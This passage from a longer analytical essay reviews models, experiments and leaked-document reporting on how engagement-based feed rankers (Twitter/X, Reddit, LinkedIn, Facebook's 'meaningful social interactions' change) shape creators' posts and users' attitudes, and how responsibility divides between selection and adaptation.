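A selector can also change what a community produces without changing any of its members. In the 1970s and 1980s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Pharmaceutical companies funded researchers like Morganroth, who published a great deal, became influential and trained others. A large trial later showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, and by one estimate the drugs killed tens of thousands of people or more.

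Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that the companies didn't need to corrupt anybody. Morganroth held the same views before the companies funded him. When another researcher, Robert Winkle, identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

Their model starts with researchers who have different methods, some of which favour the drug. Industry funds anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough, and the money lets them run more trials. From time to time, a newcomer replaces a researcher and copies the method of an existing one, with a higher chance of copying those who run more trials. Suppose that 4 of 20 researchers have drug-friendly methods and that everyone runs 75 trials per round. Then 20% of newcomers will copy one of the four. If industry pays each of the four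 to run 100 more trials, 37% of newcomers will copy them, and industry will fund those newcomers too.

In the simulations, even modest industry funding made the community less likely to settle on the truth. Industrial selection had no effect if all researchers used the same method, because industry then had no differences to select among. Holman and Bruner also found that an independent funder could make matters worse by rewarding the most productive researchers, since industry money had helped make them productive. The independent funder did better if it ignored industry-funded trials.

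Feeds may work in a similar way if new creators imitate the ones they see most. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a related loop, in which posts that get early engagement are more likely to be promoted and so get still more. If newcomers who write about medicines copy Cal because his posts are everywhere, the share of posts like Ana's will fall even if Ana never changes a word. If a researcher asked whether the algorithm had changed what they wrote, the established creators could all truthfully say no, and so could any newcomers who had never written any other way. A company can therefore be partly responsible for what people write on its platform without having changed how any individual writes.

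One weakness of the analogy is that industry in Holman and Bruner's model funds a particular conclusion, while an engagement ranker rewards whatever gets a reaction. The ranker would push creators towards provocative posts only if these tend to get more engagement than plain ones, a question the model does not address.

### Creators who choose how much to game

Creators in *Clickbait vs. Quality* can change what they post. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, give each creator two choices: how much effort to put into quality, such as checking facts, and how much to use gaming tricks, such as a sensational headline. Both increase engagement, but readers benefit from quality and dislike gaming. In the simplest version of the model:

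- engagement = quality + gaming
- cost to the creator = quality + γ × gaming, where γ is between 0 and 1
- benefit to the user = baseline + quality − gaming ÷ tolerance

The baseline is what a user gets from a post made with no effort, and a user with higher tolerance is less bothered by gaming. Because γ is below 1, creators can always get engagement with less effort by gaming.

The creators choose their posts at the same time, before a user arrives. The platform then shows the user the post with the highest engagement among those that leave the user no worse off than closing the app. The chosen creator gains 1, but every creator bears its costs whether or not its post is shown. Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing strategy alone.

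Suppose two creators compete for identical users with a baseline of 1 and a tolerance of 1, and gaming takes no effort. Each creator will add as much gaming as users will tolerate, which is the quality of the post plus 1, because the platform wouldn't show a post with more. The better post therefore also has more gaming and more engagement, so it wins. But neither creator can settle on one level of quality. If the first always chose 0.4, the second would choose 0.41 and win every time. In equilibrium, each picks a level uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A post of quality 0.4 takes 0.4 units of effort and has a 40% chance of winning a payoff of 1, so its creator's expected net gain is zero, as it is at every other level in that range.

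The table gives the average result for the post the user sees, calculated from these formulas. In the second row, gaming takes half as much effort as quality. In the last two rows, the platform ranks by quality alone or shows a post at random, so creators have no reason to game.

| How the platform chooses | Quality | Gaming | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, gaming is free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
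| By engagement, gaming costs half as much as quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

When a platform ranks by engagement and gaming is free, posts are as good as they would be if the platform ranked by quality, but creators add so much gaming that users gain nothing. Users would be better off with random recommendations, even though creators would then put no effort into their posts. Immorlica and colleagues prove this in general for identical users with a positive baseline. If the baseline is zero or lower, engagement ranking and random recommendations both leave users with no benefit.

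In the model, the most heavily gamed posts are also the best ones, because a creator can get away with a more sensational headline if the article is worth reading. These creators resemble Ben more than Cal. This makes it hard to judge a creator by a single post, since a frightening first line above solid evidence could come from someone who cares about the evidence or from someone who included just enough of it to keep readers from leaving.

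The second row of the table shows a more surprising result. When gaming takes more effort, quality falls, because creators spend effort on gaming that they would otherwise have spent on quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would no longer need to spend effort finding out how to game them. But users in this example are slightly better off when gaming takes more effort, with a benefit of 0.08 instead of 0, because the drop in gaming more than makes up for the drop in quality. The argument for publishing formulas therefore holds only if the goal is quality rather than users' overall benefit.

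### When users differ

The comparison between engagement ranking and random recommendations is less clear when some users tolerate gaming better than others. In a version of the model about watching videos, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two types of user. Engagement ranking can do better than random recommendations when the two types are fairly similar, and worse when they are far enough apart.

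Differences between users can also cause ranking by engagement to get less engagement than ranking by quality, even though it gets the most from any fixed set of posts. If there are many types of user with very different tolerances, each creator has to aim at one type and can expect to reach only a small share of users, too few to make investing much in quality worthwhile. A company that knew this would have a commercial reason to change its formula. However, quality is hard to observe, and Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might estimate it from occasional user feedback.

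### Angry tweets and favourites

Immorlica and colleagues use survey data from Twitter to test the prediction that quality and gaming are positively correlated. The 1,730 participants answered questions about ten tweets from their personalised feed and ten from a chronological feed, including how angry each tweet's author seemed on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers measure gaming by this anger rating and quality by the number of favourites, now called likes.

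Angrier tweets had more favourites, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation (1 if the angriest tweets always had the most favourites, 0 if there were no relationship) was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the time-ordered one. Among tweets that weren't about politics, it was 0.05 and almost zero, respectively.

A count of favourites is a poor measure of quality because a favourite is a form of engagement. The model implies that gaming raises engagement whether or not a post is any good, so angry tweets could collect more favourites because people like anger. The data would look much the same if Twitter's angriest authors put no effort into quality. The correlation also doesn't show that the ranker made anyone angrier, since it compares different tweets at one time, not the same authors before and after a change in ranking. The correlation is consistent with the model but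 gives little reason to prefer the model to simpler explanations.

The model strongly supports holding the company responsible, since all gaming disappears when the ranking rule changes. But this result depends on the assumption that creators care only about reach and cost. If all creators were like Ana, changing the rule would not change what they wrote. Users in the model also judge every post correctly before reading it, and never read one that leaves them worse off. A real reader who clicks on Cal's post may find out too late that it wasn't worth reading. The model therefore explains how a feed can become worthless to its users, but not how it could get around their judgment, which manipulation requires on the bypassing account.

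### Paying creators in attention

Reach can also encourage creators to do better work. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models creators who can't game the ranking. They differ in ability and choose only how much effort to put in, and they work harder when they expect more attention. Each viewer is interested in one category of content and gives something up for every minute of attention. The platform earns money by showing viewers advertisements, which they put up with as long as the feed as a whole is worth their time.

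Such a platform will sometimes show people posts that aren't worth their attention, to motivate the posts' creator. Chen and colleagues call this an attention subsidy. Suppose that 100 viewers follow a creator's subject, that each extra viewer would lead the creator to improve the quality of the post by 0.02, and that each of the 100 values quality at 1 per unit. If the platform shows the post to someone uninterested in the subject, that person loses 1 in wasted attention. But the post becomes worth 0.02 more to each of the 100 interested viewers, a total gain of 2. The platform therefore shows it to the uninterested viewer and profits from the gain by showing more advertisements to the others.

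Attention subsidies aren't necessarily against viewers' interests overall. Chen and colleagues find that a platform that knew everybody's abilities and tastes would choose the same content for viewers as someone who wanted only to maximise their total benefit, although it would then take that benefit back in advertising. With less complete information, its choice can differ. The platform gives no attention to creators below a certain ability and a substantial audience to those just above it. If it can pay creators money, it pays the most able ones, because further exposure would be an inefficient way to reward them. When advertising earns more per view, the platform relies more on money and less on showing people things they don't want to see.

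The platform in this model is more responsible for the effect on creators than the one in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, because it chooses its rule by working out how creators will respond. It shows the post to the uninterested viewer because of the effect on someone else's work. On Klenk's account that would be a clear case of indifference, since the platform's choice had nothing to do with the viewer's reasons. But the model describes what a monopoly would do if it could foresee all these effects and wanted only advertising revenue. It is not evidence that any company behaves this way. Chen and colleagues use the word "algorithm" for the resulting allocation of attention, not for the software. The formula X published has no term for how extra reach will change what an author writes next.

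Chen and colleagues assume that creators can't game the ranker, and this assumption matters just as much. If creators could respond to extra attention by writing more frightening first lines instead of doing better research, the subsidy would encourage frightening first lines. Whether more reach makes posts better or worse depends on what creators can do to earn it.

### Creators who drift with their audience

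In the models so far, creators change their posts to gain reach, but their opinions might also change. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) represents opinions as numbers between −1 and 1. Users move towards the opinions of their friends and of the creators the recommender shows them. Creators publish what they currently think and move towards the opinions of the users they reach. Everyone also stays partly attached to their initial opinion.

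For a single subject, a creator's next opinion in the model is:

next opinion = s × starting opinion + (1 − s) × (a mix of current opinion and the audience's average opinion)

Here s is the creator's stubbornness. Suppose Ana's opinion starts at 0.2, on a scale from −1 (there is nothing to worry about) to 1 (nobody should take the painkiller). The ranker shows her posts mostly to worried people whose opinions average 0.6. If s is 0.2, and the mix gives equal weight to her current opinion and her audience's, her opinion moves to 0.36 after one round and eventually settles at about 0.47 if the audience never changes its mind. If s is 0.9, her opinion hardly moves, settling at about 0.22.

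Schüepp and colleagues show that always recommending the creators whose views are closest to the user's causes creators' opinions to cluster. They propose a recommender that also uses the opinions of people connected to the user in the social network. Including more distant connections reduces the clustering but makes recommendations less satisfying.

Ana would believe every post when she wrote it and would never have tried to please the ranker. The ranker would still have changed what she wrote by affecting who replied to her. Her sincerity would count in her favour on every account of manipulation, but it wouldn't show that her posts were independent of the ranking. A company that wanted to say "we only show what people sincerely think" would first have to rule out this effect.

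The drift depends on the assumption that creators get feedback only from users the recommender sends them. That assumption doesn't suit Ana very well, because a pharmacist also hears from colleagues and customers and reads medical journals, which would keep her close to the evidence. It better fits a full-time commentator who talks mostly to followers. Schüepp and colleagues also assume that people engage most with opinions like their own, but Cal's replies come from people who disagree with him.

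### Why adaptation isn't the creator's share of the blame

It is tempting to treat selection as the ranker's contribution to a feed and adaptation as the creators'. *Clickbait vs. Quality* shows why this is a mistake. In the example with two creators and free gaming, suppose that a researcher could combine either set of posts with either way of choosing among them. The user's benefit would be:

| | Platform chooses at random | Platform chooses by engagement |
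|---|---|---|
| Posts written for random recommendations | 1 | 1 |
| Posts written for engagement ranking | 0 | 0 |

If the posts stay the same, changing how the platform selects them makes no difference to the user. All of the harm comes from adaptation, and creators do all of the gaming. But they do it because the platform ranks by engagement, and they would stop if it didn't. The harm requires both the platform's ranking rule and the creators' choices, so it can't be divided between them. In the doctors' case, the harm comes entirely from selection, so the doctors are not to blame.

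An experiment that switched only a few users to random recommendations would therefore show no benefit, because creators would have no reason to change their posts. If the platform switched everyone and gave creators time to respond, the benefit would rise from 0 to 1.

The numbers in these models are the modelers' choices or come from the invented examples, not from measurements of a feed, so we can't use them to estimate how much of what the typical user sees is due to selection and how much to adaptation. Estimating that would require changing what users see while the posts stay the same, and separately changing the rewards or feedback that creators get.

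## Experiments that change the ranking or the feedback creators get

When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand volunteers on a large platform, the people who write the posts don't notice. They write what they would have written anyway, so any difference between volunteers with different feeds comes from selection. To study adaptation, researchers have to change the reactions that particular authors receive and watch what those authors post next. Changing volunteers' feeds is much easier for outsiders, who can do it with a browser extension. Changing the reactions an author gets means changing the feeds of that author's whole audience, which a platform is in the best position to do.

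### The same ten posts in a different order

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) changed only the order of posts. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, a page of popular posts from across the site. Each screenshot held ten posts, and the researchers rotated them so that a given post appeared first for some participants and seventh for others. Participants had two minutes to pick one to three posts they wanted to read more about, then repeated the task with two other sets.

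Participants picked the top post on about 36% of the screens, but posts in the bottom five places on only about 23%. After adjusting for the posts and for people's interests, Chan and colleagues estimate that moving a post from the top to the bottom half lowered the odds of anyone picking it by about 40%. An interest in the post's topic raised the odds by about as much. Only 27 of the 585 participants said position had influenced their choices.

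Participants also rated posts for relevance, for quality, and for whether they seemed exaggerated or misleading. A post's position made no detectable difference to these ratings. Chan and colleagues had expected a difference because earlier research found that people put undue trust in highly ranked search results. If the same holds for Cal's post, first place brings him more readers, but they trust him no more than they would in eighth place. This supports the defence that the ranker decides whether Noor sees the evidence and leaves her to judge it. The support is limited because participants saw still images of posts that were all popular already, and the researchers measured only first impressions. X's ranker also selects posts from a much larger pool before ordering them, while the experiment only shuffled ten.

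### Which posts reach the screen

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, compared the two feeds that Twitter then offered. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the top ten tweets from the user's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated these tweets in random order.

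Tweets from the ranked feed seemed angrier than those from the newest-first feed by 0.47 standard deviations, based on the variation among tweets in the newest-first feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the ranked tweet would be the angrier one in about 63 of 100 random pairs with one tweet from each feed. Tweets from the ranked feed were also more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt angrier after reading them, by 0.27, and thought worse of their political opponents, by 0.17.

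Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones they were shown. Overall, users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than the newest-first ones (by 0.06), but they liked the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Together, these results are some of the best evidence for the bypassing account's case against the ranker, because that account compares what people do with what they would choose on reflection. But the gap is small, and people reflect only a little when they quickly rate the fifteenth tweet in a survey.

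The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less hostile than the ranked feed. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. These users would still have chosen to see Cal insult their opponents, which is some evidence for the company's defence that it gives audiences what they want.

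Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, separate users' choice of accounts to follow from the ranker's treatment of those accounts' posts. They recorded the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024, asked which basic values, such as caring or tradition, mattered to them, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed broadly shared their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values the ranker favoured among those accounts' posts were slightly negatively correlated with users' own, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

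Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted what fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more to posts that didn't, and X's ranker weighted predicted replies far more heavily than predicted likes. A Democrat who keeps correcting Cal would then see more of Cal's posts. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on 961 reactions, few of them replies, from 149 people, and the researchers observed feeds without changing them. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

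### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave X users a browser extension that reordered their ranked feed before it appeared. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

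The study ran for ten days in summer 2024, and the extension left feeds alone for the first three. In one experiment, which 727 people finished, it then pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a random group, which cut their exposure by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than people whose feeds stayed the same, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder.

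Those changes are small, and the margins of error nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group). Piccardi and colleagues point out that they equal about three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party, which is a lot for one week. In surveys shown in the feed, participants also reported feeling about 5 points less or more angry, again out of 100, depending on their group, but that difference was gone by the final questionnaire. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

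The hostile posts were the same whether or not the extension moved them, so the rearrangement alone changed how readers felt. A ranker can therefore affect people's attitudes without anyone writing anything new. But moving the posts down helped only because seeing them made people colder, so the result doesn't show that the people who wrote them are blameless.

The experiment also gives some evidence against a company's claim that it has to show such posts to keep its users. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. They add that the differences mostly went in the expected direction, so a larger study might find a small loss. The experiment doesn't show how much hostility X's ranker adds, because every participant started from the ranked feed. The comparison by Milli and colleagues is more useful for that.

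### Switching the ranker on and off

In the largest of these experiments, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to either the ranked feed or the newest-first feed and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks in the summer of 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026).

About 1,200 of the participants had been using the newest-first feed. Those the experiment moved to the ranked feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those left on newest-first. The other 3,760 or so had been using the ranked feed, and moving them to newest-first made no significant difference to their views. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram also switched the ranker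 off and found no political effect.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that a ranker can keep affecting what people see after it is switched off, because they still follow accounts they began following while it was on. Seeing little change after switching it off therefore wouldn't show that it had never mattered. The ranked feed contained 27% more posts by political activists than the newest-first feed, and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who moved to it began to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to newest-first, their feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left it. However, the researchers couldn't rule out that people who had deliberately chosen the newest-first feed react differently to a ranker.

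This treatment isolates the ranker's effect much less cleanly than rotating ten screenshots, because it changed the order of posts, added posts by strangers and led users to follow new accounts. Creators' posts were the same for everyone, so the whole effect still comes from selection, but the ranker and the users selected together, because users chose which new accounts to follow.

Neither switch changed how warmly people felt about the opposing party, although Milli and colleagues found that ranked tweets made readers think worse of their opponents. The results are compatible because Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet right after the user read it, while Gauthier and colleagues asked about the party in general weeks later. Piccardi and colleagues did find a lasting change after a week, but they moved only hostile posts, whereas switching the whole ranker also brings in a lot of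 entertainment.

### Giving authors more reactions

For the other side of the question, an older test at LinkedIn shows how a platform can measure authors' responses. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, describe a change to the ranking formula that was meant to get more people to post. Simplified, the score became:

score = α × value to the reader + (1 − α) × P(reader reacts) × value of a reaction to the author

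The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much readers count compared with authors. In LinkedIn's earlier version, the last term was e^(−expected reactions), so it was 1 for an author expected to get no reactions and about 0.05 for one expected to get three. Tu and colleagues replaced this rule of thumb with a statistical estimate of how much one more reaction would raise the chance that the author would post again within a week. People who visited only about once a month were the most sensitive to an extra reaction.

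An ordinary experiment can't test such a change, because the reactions an author gets come from other people's feeds. LinkedIn therefore randomly divided a sample of authors into two groups, left the authors' own feeds alone, and changed their connections' feeds. If one group then posted more, the cause was the reactions its authors had received.

The earlier version raised the number of creators who came back to post again by 5.3%, compared with a formula that ignored creators. The new model added another 3.5%, but that could easily have been chance. Readers' activity stayed about the same or rose slightly. So creators respond to a ranker that sends them more reactions, at least by continuing to post. The effect is modest, and LinkedIn probably underestimated it because the creators' networks overlapped.

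LinkedIn's formula applied something like the attention subsidy in Chen and colleagues' model. Some users saw a post higher in their feeds because their reaction might keep a stranger or a colleague posting. On Klenk's account, that would be indifference, as in the model, even though the purpose was to help authors and readers weren't visibly worse off.

Tu and colleagues counted posts, comments and reshares but didn't examine what people wrote, so their experiment can't show whether reactions would lead Ben to write a more frightening first line. A study by Gurjar and others, mentioned by Chan and colleagues, comes closer to answering that question. Users who suddenly became popular posted more often, and their new posts resembled the one that had made them popular. But popularity wasn't assigned at random, so a user whose first post about a health scare became popular may have written more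 about it because the scare was growing.

A laboratory experiment on listeners suggests how researchers could test this properly. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people use a music player and told them different things about how its algorithm learned their tastes. Those told that it learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it learned mainly from listening time.

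Researchers could do the same with creators by telling some that replies count most and others that likes do, then comparing the first lines of their posts. The result for listeners also matters because, if audiences change their reactions to suit the ranker, a reply is partly a response to the ranking rule, and the company can't treat it as independent evidence of what people want.

### Why the shares may not add up

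Reranking experiments can estimate the ranker's share of a bad feed, and feedback experiments can estimate the creators' share. Even if both experiments are perfect, the two shares may not add up to the whole.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the typical user sees ten posts about painkillers and we count the frightening ones. If creators write with no ranker in mind, 10% of all painkiller posts are frightening, and if they write for an engagement ranker, 30% are. A newest-first feed shows frightening posts in proportion to how common they are, and the engagement ranker shows twice that proportion.

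| Frightening posts among the ten | Newest-first feed | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Creators write with no ranker in mind | 1 | 2 |
| Creators write for the ranker | 3 | 6 |

Once creators have adapted to engagement ranking, it raises the number of frightening posts from 1 to 6, an increase of 5. A researcher who reranks the feed today finds creators already writing for the ranker, so she compares 6 with 3 and concludes that selection causes 3 of the 5 extra posts, or 60%. A colleague who keeps the ranker and could somehow restore the old writing habits would compare 6 with 2 and conclude that adaptation causes 4 of the 5, or 80%, which brings the two shares to a total of 140%.

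An experiment that started on a platform that had never ranked anything would have had the opposite problem. Adding the ranker alone gives 1 extra post, and changing the writing alone gives 2, which leaves 2 of the 5 unexplained. Those 2 appear only when the ranker doubles the reach of frightening posts that creators wouldn't have written without the ranker.

Some methods force the shares to add up. One is to average the two answers for each cause, which gives selection 2 posts and adaptation 3, or 40% and 60%. Game theorists call this the Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of joint work. Another is to say that ranking doubled the number and adaptation tripled it, which exactly accounts for the rise from 1 to 6. Both are reasonable descriptions of the table, but neither makes creators 60% to blame. The 60% is the share of the increase that came through adaptation, and the creators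 in this example changed their writing only in response to the company's rule.

The real experiments on reranking all belong in the bottom row of the table. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, so when Milli and colleagues compared the two feeds in 2023, creators had already had seven years to learn what did well, and both feeds contained posts that reflected what they had learned. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the long-term effects of ranking may be larger than the ones they measured. In the invented example, the long-term effect would be 5 posts, while the reranking experiment finds 3. That experiment would also overstate the ranker's effect on posts that nobody has written for it, which is only 1 post.

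LinkedIn's method could in principle fill in the missing row. A platform would randomly pick some authors and show their posts to all their followers in time order for several months, while other authors stayed with the ranker. It would then show both groups' posts to new readers, some with engagement ranking and some newest first, which would give all four numbers. The experiment would still miss some adaptation, because authors in the time-ordered group would see Cal's posts doing well and might copy them.

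Knowing all four numbers would help in deciding what to do. In the example, a company that switched to newest-first would immediately halve the number of frightening posts, and could expect it to fall to 1 as creators lost their reason to write them. Ben could change only his own posts, which would make almost no difference to the total. This difference is a better guide to responsibility than any percentage, because it shows what each of them could have prevented.

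### Whether readers got reasons

None of these experiments recorded whether the influence revealed reasons, which matters on the indifference account. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth. A post that argued against any compromise with the other party and listed the agreements it had broken could lower a reader's rating by two degrees, and so could a post that simply called its voters stupid. Likewise, the people who became more conservative in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment may have read good arguments or got used to a point of view by seeing it every day.

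The closest substitutes are ratings of whether a post seemed misleading and of whether users wanted to see more like it. The first kind of rating is about the post and doesn't show why the ranker chose it. As for the second, users can want posts that give them no reasons, as the popularity of attacks on the other side shows, and can tire of posts that give them good reasons.

This gap hardly affects the indifference account's conclusion about the ranking rule, which depends on the formula. It matters a great deal for the bypassing account and for deciding how badly readers have been treated. Researchers could narrow it with existing methods. They could have people sort the hostile posts into those that support their claims and those that only insult, then move each kind up and down the feed separately to see which changes readers' minds. If the insults caused most of the change, the bypassing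 account would support a much stronger case against a ranker that promotes them. If the supported claims did, the typical user would be closer to Noor's position than critics of feeds suppose.

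## What creators and companies did when ranking rules and payments changed

When a company changes its ranking formula for everyone, creators have a reason to write differently, which an experiment on a few thousand volunteers doesn't give them. But the change leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Outsiders have to rely on company records, creators' statements and traffic figures, and can seldom rule out that an election, a political crisis or a change in public taste had the same effect. Facebook's 2018 decision to rank posts by how much conversation they would start is unusually well documented.

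### Thirty points for a comment

In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. Metz reported for CNN Business that by December the company planned to rank posts by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, announced that the ranker would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show them higher. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change was for users' well-being, because research suggested that passively watching videos did people less good than contact with others.

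Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents in 2021 that point to a commercial motive as well. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used them in a Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, and found that staff feared people would eventually stop using Facebook. They also found that Facebook judged the change with a point system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other.

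Suppose that a political party posts two proposals, and 1,000 people see each. The numbers are invented and leave out the multipliers.

| Proposal | Likes | Significant comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money for school buses | 300 | 10 | 600 |
| Closing the border | 100 | 60 | 1,900 |

The second proposal earns more than three times as many points as the first, although only a third as many people like it. It would do so even if all 60 commenters objected to it.

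Users spent less time on Facebook after the change, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Fortune (2018) put the drop at about 5% by the end of January. But the fall in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved in Facebook's tests. The change also brought some of the benefits Zuckerberg had promised. According to one internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz report that the effects of rewarding comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

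### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was doing best. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, the comments alone earned 480,000 points, the same as 480,000 likes. Peretti said news videos and articles about animals or self-care had trouble reaching people, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

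Political parties had similar complaints. Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policies to do better on Facebook.

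The claim about policies is the most serious. A party that believes in its border policy and states it more harshly to gain reach is doing what Ben does with his first line, but a party that adopts a border policy because posts about it reach more people is closer to Cal, or to Gorin's Candidate Green, who takes her positions from opinion polls. Green at least asks a sample of voters what they want, while a party that takes its positions from comments hears mostly from people who felt strongly enough to write one.

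These statements link the ranking rule to the posts more directly than traffic figures could, because they come from people who decided what to post. But those people also had a motive to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a party that has become more negative would rather blame an algorithm than itself. Nobody outside the Polish party checked its estimate, and the estimate doesn't show that the party wrote more attacks. A party with 50 positive and 50 negative posts a month can reach 80% negative by replacing 30 positive posts with attacks, or by keeping its 50 attacks and cutting its positive posts to about 12. In the second case, the party publishes no more attacks than before and has only dropped posts that no longer reach many people.

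### Measuring what people posted

Figures from sources other than political parties and publishers are harder to connect to the formula. Hagey and Horwitz cite research by the security firm Constella Intelligence, which found that the percentage of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. Facebook changed its formula during those months, but the clashes would have made Spaniards angrier under any formula.

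In the United States, Kevin Reuning and colleagues found that total shares of posts by local Republican parties doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democratic parties posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that the researchers think Facebook's ranking may have caused this, but that it is difficult to know for sure. The doubling could reflect what Republicans wrote, what the ranker promoted or what their readers chose to share.

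Parties also behaved very differently under the same ranking formula. MEMO 98, a Slovak media-monitoring organisation, recorded what parties in four countries posted on Facebook around the 2019 European elections. Two Hungarian parties wrote half of the 292 posts about migration, with 105 from Fidesz, the ruling party, and 41 from Jobbik. Almost all of these were hostile to migrants. The formula alone can't explain this difference between parties, so their own strategies and their voters' concerns must account for much of it.

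The traffic figures cause trouble for both sides. In the first half of 2018, according to the data firm Comscore, BuzzFeed's traffic was 13% lower than in the previous six months, ABC News's 12% lower and Breitbart's 46% lower. Breitbart is a right-wing site known for provocative stories, so a rule that did nothing but favour provocation should have helped it. The change also moved publishers' posts down to make room for those of friends and family, and for Breitbart that apparently mattered more. At the same time, a drop of that size is awkward for anyone who thinks that feeds merely reflect demand, since nearly half of Breitbart's audience is unlikely to have lost interest within a few months. (Comscore's totals include visits that didn't come from Facebook, so part of the drop may have had other causes.)

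A better test would follow the same parties on Facebook and on a platform that didn't change its ranking formula in 2018. An election or a crisis in Catalonia would affect their posts on both platforms, but Facebook's new rule should mainly affect their Facebook posts.

### What Facebook knew, and what it changed

Facebook had better information than any outsider, and the leaked documents show roughly when it got it. The table follows Hagey and Horwitz's account.

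| When | What Facebook learned or did |
|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | In repeated surveys, many users said that their feeds had got worse |
| Autumn 2018 | Peretti complained that divisive posts did best |
| April 2019 | Researchers reported what the European parties had told them, and a data scientist proposed limiting reshares that reach strangers |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook weakened the boost for posts likely to spread through chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics and in a few countries |
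| April 2020 | Zuckerberg declined to extend this widely, and said he wouldn't launch it if it cost much MSI |
| August 2021 | Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts |

The boost for chains of reshares raised a post's score if the ranker predicted that people further down the chain would comment on it or share it. A user could see a post partly because of how strangers were predicted to react after he passed it on. LinkedIn's formula similarly counted what a reader's reaction was worth to the author. On the indifference account, this is one of the clearest cases of manipulation in a real ranker, because other people's predicted reactions don't give the user a reason to do anything.

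Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing in some societies for decades. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that people will exploit any system that optimises for something, and that the company had a team to deal with such exploitation. Facebook also posted that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" couldn't support fair conclusions about the company, Fortune (2021) reported.

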